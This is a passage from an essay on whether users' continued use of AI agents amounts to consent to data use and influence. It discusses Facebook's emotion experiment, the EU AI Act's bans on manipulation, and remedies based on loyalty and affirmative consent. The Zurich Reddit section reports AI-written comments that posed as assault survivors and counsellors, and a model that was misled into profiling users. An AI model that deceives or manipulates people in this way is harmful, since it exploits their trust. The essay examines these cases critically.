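Samuel Director defends framing more fully in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*. He argues that the two descriptions contain the same information, so a doctor who picks one isn't deceiving anyone. Giving both wouldn't avoid the problem, because patients react to whichever comes first. Director also describes a salesman who tells a customer that 90% of a type of couch last more than five years, without adding that 10% fail sooner. The customer has surely consented to buy the couch, because otherwise hardly anyone would have consented to a restaurant meal.

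A critic can answer with Noggle's example of a man on a crowded train. The man is bound to bump into somebody, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival out of the door. Director thinks the example shows only that we shouldn't nudge people into harm. Director assumes that the doctor acts in good faith and steers the patient towards what the patient herself wants.

Director seems right about the couch, and Hanna's view would threaten consent to surgery as much as consent to AI. But the defence covers less of what a provider might do than it first appears to. "Help your assistant improve" leaves out most of the information in "let us train on your conversations", so the two aren't descriptions of the same fact. And although a provider has to choose some wording, it doesn't have to test fifty wordings on a million users and show each person the one most likely to make her agree.

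### Objection 4: consent given once can't cover a changing aim

Marta asks the agent to nag her about her blood sugar. Six months later, the provider changes the agent's instructions, and it starts nagging her to buy the premium plan. She still uses the agent and hasn't cancelled the nagging.

The objection is correct about this case, but it shows only that her consent had a limited scope. The provider needs new permission when the aim changes, but not when the agent just finds a better time of day for its reminders. Cases in between are harder. If Marta asks for help to "be healthier", she may not have meant to include her drinking, and an agent that isn't sure can ask her.

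### Facebook's emotion experiment

Companies and researchers have already tried to influence people who had barely consented. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between friends online. It withheld some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on Facebook users who didn't know about it. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts. The paper argues that the users had all accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research".

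The experiment caused a public outcry. Forbes reported that the policy in force at the time hadn't mentioned research, and that Facebook had added the word four months later. The journal, PNAS, published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It also acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules on human research.

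The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the study in Nature, arguing that Facebook had interfered with people's minds no more than usual. That is a reasonable point about harm, since Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw and the study's effect was tiny, but it's a weaker point about consent. Users who accept a feed meant to show them what interests them haven't thereby agreed to let Facebook test whether it can lower their mood. They didn't know or share that purpose, and the only way to refuse was to stop using Facebook, which they had no reason to do.

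### AI commenters on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview forum, where members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. These members had asked to be persuaded, but the researchers broke the forum's rules by not telling anyone that a machine had written the comments.

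In some of the comments, the AI posed as a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model first guessed the target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The researchers told that model not to worry about privacy, falsely claiming that the users had given informed consent.

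A draft paper reported that the AI earned deltas several times as often as human commenters did. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. An ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but maintained that the subject's importance justified the study, which they said wouldn't have worked if people had known.

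Of all the people in this report, these members came closest to consenting through their actions to being persuaded. They knew what the comments were for, wanted good counterarguments, and could ignore any comment. If a comment contained only a sound argument, a defender can fairly say that it was just as sound coming from a machine. But a survivor's story persuades people because they believe it happened to someone. Members had invited arguments from people they assumed were telling the truth about themselves, and the false stories would be manipulation under both Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account.

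### What European law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if several other things are also true:

1. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
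2. It leads someone to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An agent that tricked Marta into paying €20 too much for a meter probably wouldn't meet the last condition, but one that used such techniques to talk her out of taking her insulin would. A provider can't escape the ban just by showing that it never meant to distort anybody's behaviour, because the effect is enough.

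Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that distort behaviour by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. *Enslaving Minds* (Ligthart, 2025) reports that the European Commission's guidelines give the example of addictive games that exploit children's lack of self-control. The Act's example of an economic situation is extreme poverty, so Marta's being a bit short of money might not count.

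Neither ban has an exception for people who consent. Ligthart explores a possible reason to allow no exception in the worst cases. International law prohibits slavery absolutely because it is an extreme form of exploitation, and he suggests that freedom of thought might likewise rule out severe exploitation of people's mental weaknesses. This resembles Simmons's view that nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Applying this reasoning to a pushy shopping assistant would be absurd, but it makes more sense for an agent that keeps a compulsive user spending for months and profits from her losses.

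Recital 29, one of the notes that explain the Act, does mention consent. It says the bans shouldn't affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, and it gives the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives as an example of what those may require. It also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

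Suppose Marta's clinic offers her an agent that treats a fear of needles, partly through techniques she won't notice at the time. The clinic explains this and she signs a form. The passage about treatment in Recital 29 is meant for this kind of arrangement. If a general-purpose agent tried the same techniques on her because she had mentioned needles, the passage wouldn't cover it just because she kept replying.

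## What could justify data use and influence if continued use does not?

When a clinic explains its treatment for a fear of needles and then asks Marta to sign a form, it has a justification that an AI provider relying on her continued use lacks. The provider could likewise explain its practices and ask more clearly whether she agrees to them. It could also defend some practices by showing that they treat her well, whether or not she agreed to them. Lawyers and philosophers have developed both approaches, mostly for websites and social media.

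### Better questions

The simplest improvement is to ask users about each purpose separately, so that Marta could allow training and refuse advertising. Meta's terms instead treat using Facebook as accepting personalized ads. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) quotes their wording, "By using our Products, you agree that we can show you personalized ads".

A provider can also wait to ask until the question matters. When Marta signs up, she can't say much about whether she would mind training on a diagnosis she hasn't received yet. If the software detected that a conversation had turned to her health, it could ask whether to leave the thread out of training. The closest test of such timing is the barking-dog experiment, in which a warning during the chat helped and a briefing beforehand didn't reliably help, but that experiment was about influence rather than data.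 The software would also have to infer that Marta is talking about her health before it could ask, which seems acceptable if the provider uses the inference only to ask the question and then deletes it.

Permission can also expire. Medical researchers use the term *dynamic consent* for letting participants learn about new studies through an online account and change their choices over time, instead of signing once. An AI provider could remind Marta every year what she has allowed and ask whether to continue. If she ignored the reminder, the permission would have to lapse, because otherwise the provider would be relying on her silence again. Renewal can't undo training that has already happened.

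### Affirmative consent

Affirmative consent began as a response to sexual assault. Critics of the slogan "no means no" thought it left women responsible for refusing. Under affirmative consent, whoever wants something has to ask for it, and silence means no. Antioch College in Ohio wrote this into its rules in 1991. Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021), in *Yes*, apply the idea to social media and give consent five conditions:

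- **Voluntary:** the person agrees freely and with enthusiasm.
- **Informed:** she has correct information in a form she can use.
- **Revertible:** she can change her mind at any time.
- **Specific:** her yes to one action doesn't cover others.
- **Unburdensome:** the process isn't so tiring that she says yes when she would rather say no.

They turn these conditions into 35 design ideas, such as an app that asks people before adding them to a group chat. These proposals are untested, so they don't show whether users would welcome such questions or answer them carefully.

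Enthusiasm seems the wrong standard for consent to data use. It makes sense for sex, where reluctant agreement is a warning sign, but hardly anyone is enthusiastic about having their data used to train a language model. If a user understands a request to train on her conversations and says "fine, I don't mind", she has consented.

Im and colleagues say their framework works best for dealings between people. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) extends it to the data that mental health services collect, and criticizes how often consent there has become an issue only after harm and a court case. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), on voice assistants, matches the framework's five conditions to passages in the GDPR. The match is weakest for "unburdensome", because the passage it cites calls for clear language and an accessible form, and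 even clear requests can be a burden when there are many of them.

### Too many requests

Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) argues that better consent requests can't solve the problem because "express consent cannot scale". He cites an estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. More requests would add to the click fatigue that cookie banners already cause. He also worries that a firm with a million recorded clicks may feel entitled to use the data more aggressively than one that relies on silence and knows its position is doubtful.

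Asking for consent less often also has a drawback. Solove describes an American law that required people's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed a single consent to cover every video for two years. The law professor William McGeveran objected that people who decide about each video tend to think about what it reveals. Someone who gives blanket consent may forget about the film she wouldn't want her colleagues to see.

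The problem of scale is less serious for AI agents than for websites, though. Marta might visit hundreds of sites in a month, but she probably uses only one or two agents. Her provider could ask about training and personalised ads when she signs up, check once a year, and ask again when a conversation turns to something sensitive. That might be half a dozen questions a year, which isn't many for a service she uses every day. The problem returns when her agent deals with other companies that each ask for permission too.

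Marta's agent could answer those requests according to her instructions. Earlier attempts to automate consent, such as the Do Not Track setting in web browsers, had little effect, and Solove doubts that software can weigh risks that depend so much on context. An agent that knows Marta could probably do better than a browser setting. But it shouldn't answer its own provider's requests, because the provider would then control both the request and the response.

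### Should the agent do the asking?

Unlike a form that nobody reads, an agent can explain training in words Marta understands, answer her questions, and raise the subject when it is relevant.

But an agent that is good at explaining is also good at persuading, and its provider benefits if she says yes. She may also find it awkward to refuse a helpful agent. A GDPR passage quoted in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* says consent shouldn't justify data use where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides. That is a reason not to add to a large company's advantage, though it doesn't rule out every request the company makes.

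A sensible compromise is to have the agent explain the choice and a plain screen with fixed wording collect the answer. If Marta said no, the agent wouldn't bring the subject up again unless she did. A provider could test this by randomly assigning users to get the request from the agent, get it on the screen, or hear the agent's explanation and then see the screen. A week later, researchers could ask users what they had agreed to and whether they wanted to reverse it. The best version would be the one whose users understood their choice and stood by it, even if fewer said yes.

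### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* relies less on asking permission. As Tran and colleagues explain, it describes any movement of information by its type, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the terms on which it moves, called the "transmission principle". Privacy is intact when the movement fits the norms of its setting. A doctor can send Marta's blood results to a specialist who is treating her, but not to her employer. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, so under this theory a use can be acceptable without anyone's agreement, and some uses can be wrong even if people clicked to accept them. Nissenbaum also allows new practices to replace old norms if they serve the purposes of the setting better.

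The main difficulty is that norms for AI agents aren't settled. Sending Marta's diagnosis to an advertising system looks outrageous if her agent is like a dietitian, but people are used to similar sharing by search engines. Companies can also change what people expect by keeping up a practice for long enough. Nissenbaum can answer that a practice isn't justified just because it is common, but then someone has to decide what health advice is for and whether training models serves that purpose.

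Tran and colleagues' survey gives the theory only limited support. They expected people to be more worried about sharing chats with an insurer or a big technology company than with a hospital, but found no detectable difference. They also found none between chats about health and chats about work. Removing identifying details raised ratings of appropriateness by about 2 points out of 100, and anonymising the chats raised them by about 1.4. The researchers acknowledge that users may draw distinctions the scenarios didn't capture.

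### Loyalty

We tell lawyers embarrassing things because we need their help, and the law stops them from using those things against us. The law professor Jack Balkin argues that some online companies are in a similar position and should be "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary has to act in another person's interests, though Balkin would give these companies lighter duties than doctors or lawyers have.

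Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog develop a version of this idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). A company would owe this duty when it invites someone's trust and controls her data and what she sees, and she makes herself vulnerable by relying on it. An agent that encourages Marta to discuss her health fits this description well.

A company's loyalty to a user could mean doing what she says or doing what is good for her. Lawyers generally have to follow their clients' wishes, even foolish ones, but a trustee can refuse to spend a teenage orphan's money on a sports car. Richards and Hartzog choose the trustee model for consumers, because companies know so much more than consumers do.

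*A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) offers a draft statute that would impose a duty of loyalty on companies. A company couldn't use data or design technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. A conflict exists when the company's benefits are out of proportion to the risks those people bear. Users' consent is irrelevant to this test, just as shoppers can't consent to unsafe food, and users generally can't waive the duty.

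The duty extends only as far as people's exposure. For example, Google wouldn't have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, though a dental app might have to. Neither company could sell users' data to insurers who might use it against them. Only people who entrusted a company with their data or online experience could sue for disloyalty, so the duty might not help Marta's sister, who has never used the agent.

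Under stricter rules for particular activities, a company could collect only what is strictly necessary for the service someone requested or for a legitimate interest. It couldn't target ads based on people's activity on other companies' services or use deceptive or abusive designs.

Hartzog and Richards (2022) acknowledge in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* that critics have called such duties unworkable and vague. The draft statute is open to this complaint. The essay quotes the statute's central test once as forbidding a "disproportionate" allocation of benefits and once as forbidding a "significantly disproportionate" one, and a good deal of money could depend on the extra word. It is also hard to say what is strictly necessary for an undefined service. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude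 and Gemini, and found that none clearly described its features. A provider that promised "an assistant that keeps improving" could say that training was necessary to deliver it.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raise a deeper objection in a 2019 article. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from the very practices that harm users. This conflict doesn't seem to rule out a duty to users, because directors already have to obey safety laws that cost shareholders money. But judges would sometimes have to rule that a company's main source of income was disloyal to users, and they may be reluctant to do that under a vague standard.

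### Murky consent

Solove wants to keep consent but give it much less power. He thinks most consent to data use is a fiction, and that the law should treat it as "murky consent", a weak licence that regulators can easily overturn. A company relying on it would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect reasonable expectations, put people's interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks.

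How a company asks would depend on the risk. A notice with an opt-out might be enough for a stew recipe, but riskier uses would need an opt-in, and the riskiest would need warnings that slow people down. Solove applies the duty about expectations to AI. If people wouldn't reasonably expect a company to train on their data, neither adding a sentence to the privacy policy nor making them click on it would help.

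Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, replies to Solove that a company relying on consent should have to get meaningful consent at every level of risk. She also points out that Solove doesn't make clear what counts as high risk. This is particularly a problem for AI agents, because a conversation can go from a recipe to a diagnosis in one message.

Solove says the law should ask what people would agree to if they could give meaningful consent. That is hypothetical consent, so Simmons's criticism applies to it. Solove might not mind, since he calls the consent fictional. But then the other duties provide nearly all the justification, and it isn't obvious why companies should still ask people to click to consent. He answers that a system without consent would be too controlling.

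He also wants companies to feel that relying on murky consent is "like walking a minefield". That may make them careful, but a large provider can afford lawyers to manage the legal risk, and a small competitor may not be able to.

### The proposals applied to Marta

The table applies the four main proposals to Marta's conversation. Their authors don't discuss her case, so some of the entries are debatable.

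| Use | Affirmative consent | Contextual integrity | Duty of loyalty | Murky consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering her | Yes, she asked | Yes, this is why she sent the message | Yes, the service requires it | Yes, a simple notice is enough |
| Safety monitoring | Only if she agrees, so people misusing the agent could refuse | Yes, if reviewers use the chats only for safety | Yes, if strictly necessary | Yes, if people expect it and the risk is reasonable |
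| Training | After a separate yes, with a way to stop future use | Perhaps for the recipe, but harder to justify for the diagnosis | Only if necessary and the provider's gain isn't out of proportion to her risk | If people reasonably expect it, with an opt-in for the diagnosis |
| Personalised advertising | After a separate yes | Unlikely for the diagnosis | Not with data from other companies' services, and otherwise only if it isn't against her interests | With an opt-in, if it doesn't put the provider's interests before hers |
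| Persuasion for a third party | Only if she knows who is paying and agrees | Unclear, as the theory is about information rather than influence | Not if it steers her against her interests | Not if it is deceptive or disloyal |

Safety monitoring is the clearest case in which consent is the wrong basis for data use. Such monitoring still needs limits, because a provider could otherwise describe almost any reading of users' chats as a safety measure.

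The proposals differ most on training. Under affirmative consent, Marta can allow or refuse it for any reason or none. Under the other three, her answer matters less than what people expect, how much risk they bear and who benefits. A provider that removed names, excluded health conversations and let users opt out would have a fairly good case under those three for training on the stew recipe, even if she never clicked on anything, but these measures wouldn't satisfy affirmative consent.

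None of these approaches makes much use of the fact that Marta kept talking.

### People who want the trade

Suppose another user, Ben, also has diabetes. He has read the terms and would rather see personalised ads for glucose meters than pay $20 a month, and he finds some of the ads useful. Under the draft loyalty statute, his informed agreement wouldn't count in the provider's favour. If a regulator decided the ads were disloyal to users in general, Ben would lose a deal he understood and wanted.

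That is a serious objection, and Solove shares some of the worry behind it. He points out that some people want to exchange data for discounts or free services, and that people should be free to make some choices that aren't in their best interests. Richards and colleagues reply that a loyalty rule preserves choice by letting people choose without worrying that they will authorise a betrayal, but Ben doesn't regard the ads as a betrayal.

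The comparison with food safety supports only some limits. Banning tainted food takes away very little freedom because nobody wants it, whereas many people want unhealthy food and the law lets them buy it. Personalised ads are more like unhealthy food. An agent that secretly steers people towards a worse meter is more like tainted food, since few people would choose it if they understood what they were getting.

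Limits can also cost people money. Advertising helps pay for free accounts, and a provider that loses some of that income might raise its prices or allow free users fewer messages. Marta, who is already short of money, would notice that sooner than a rich user. Limits on training might make models worse, perhaps especially for people with unusual problems or less common languages. The size of these effects depends on how much data and revenue a provider would lose. It could still sell generic ads and train on the conversations of users who agree, which would reduce the losses but might not eliminate them.

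The best compromise for personalised ads is probably to turn them off by default and let users like Ben turn them on. He would only have to answer one question, and people who had never thought about it would stay protected. Some users would still agree only because they couldn't afford the paid version. Banning the trade wouldn't make that version affordable, so it would help them only if the provider then offered something better.

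An opt-in is harder to defend when the harm falls on someone else. If Ben tells the agent about his brother's drinking, a rule against using that information for advertising would protect his brother, so it wouldn't be paternalistic towards Ben.
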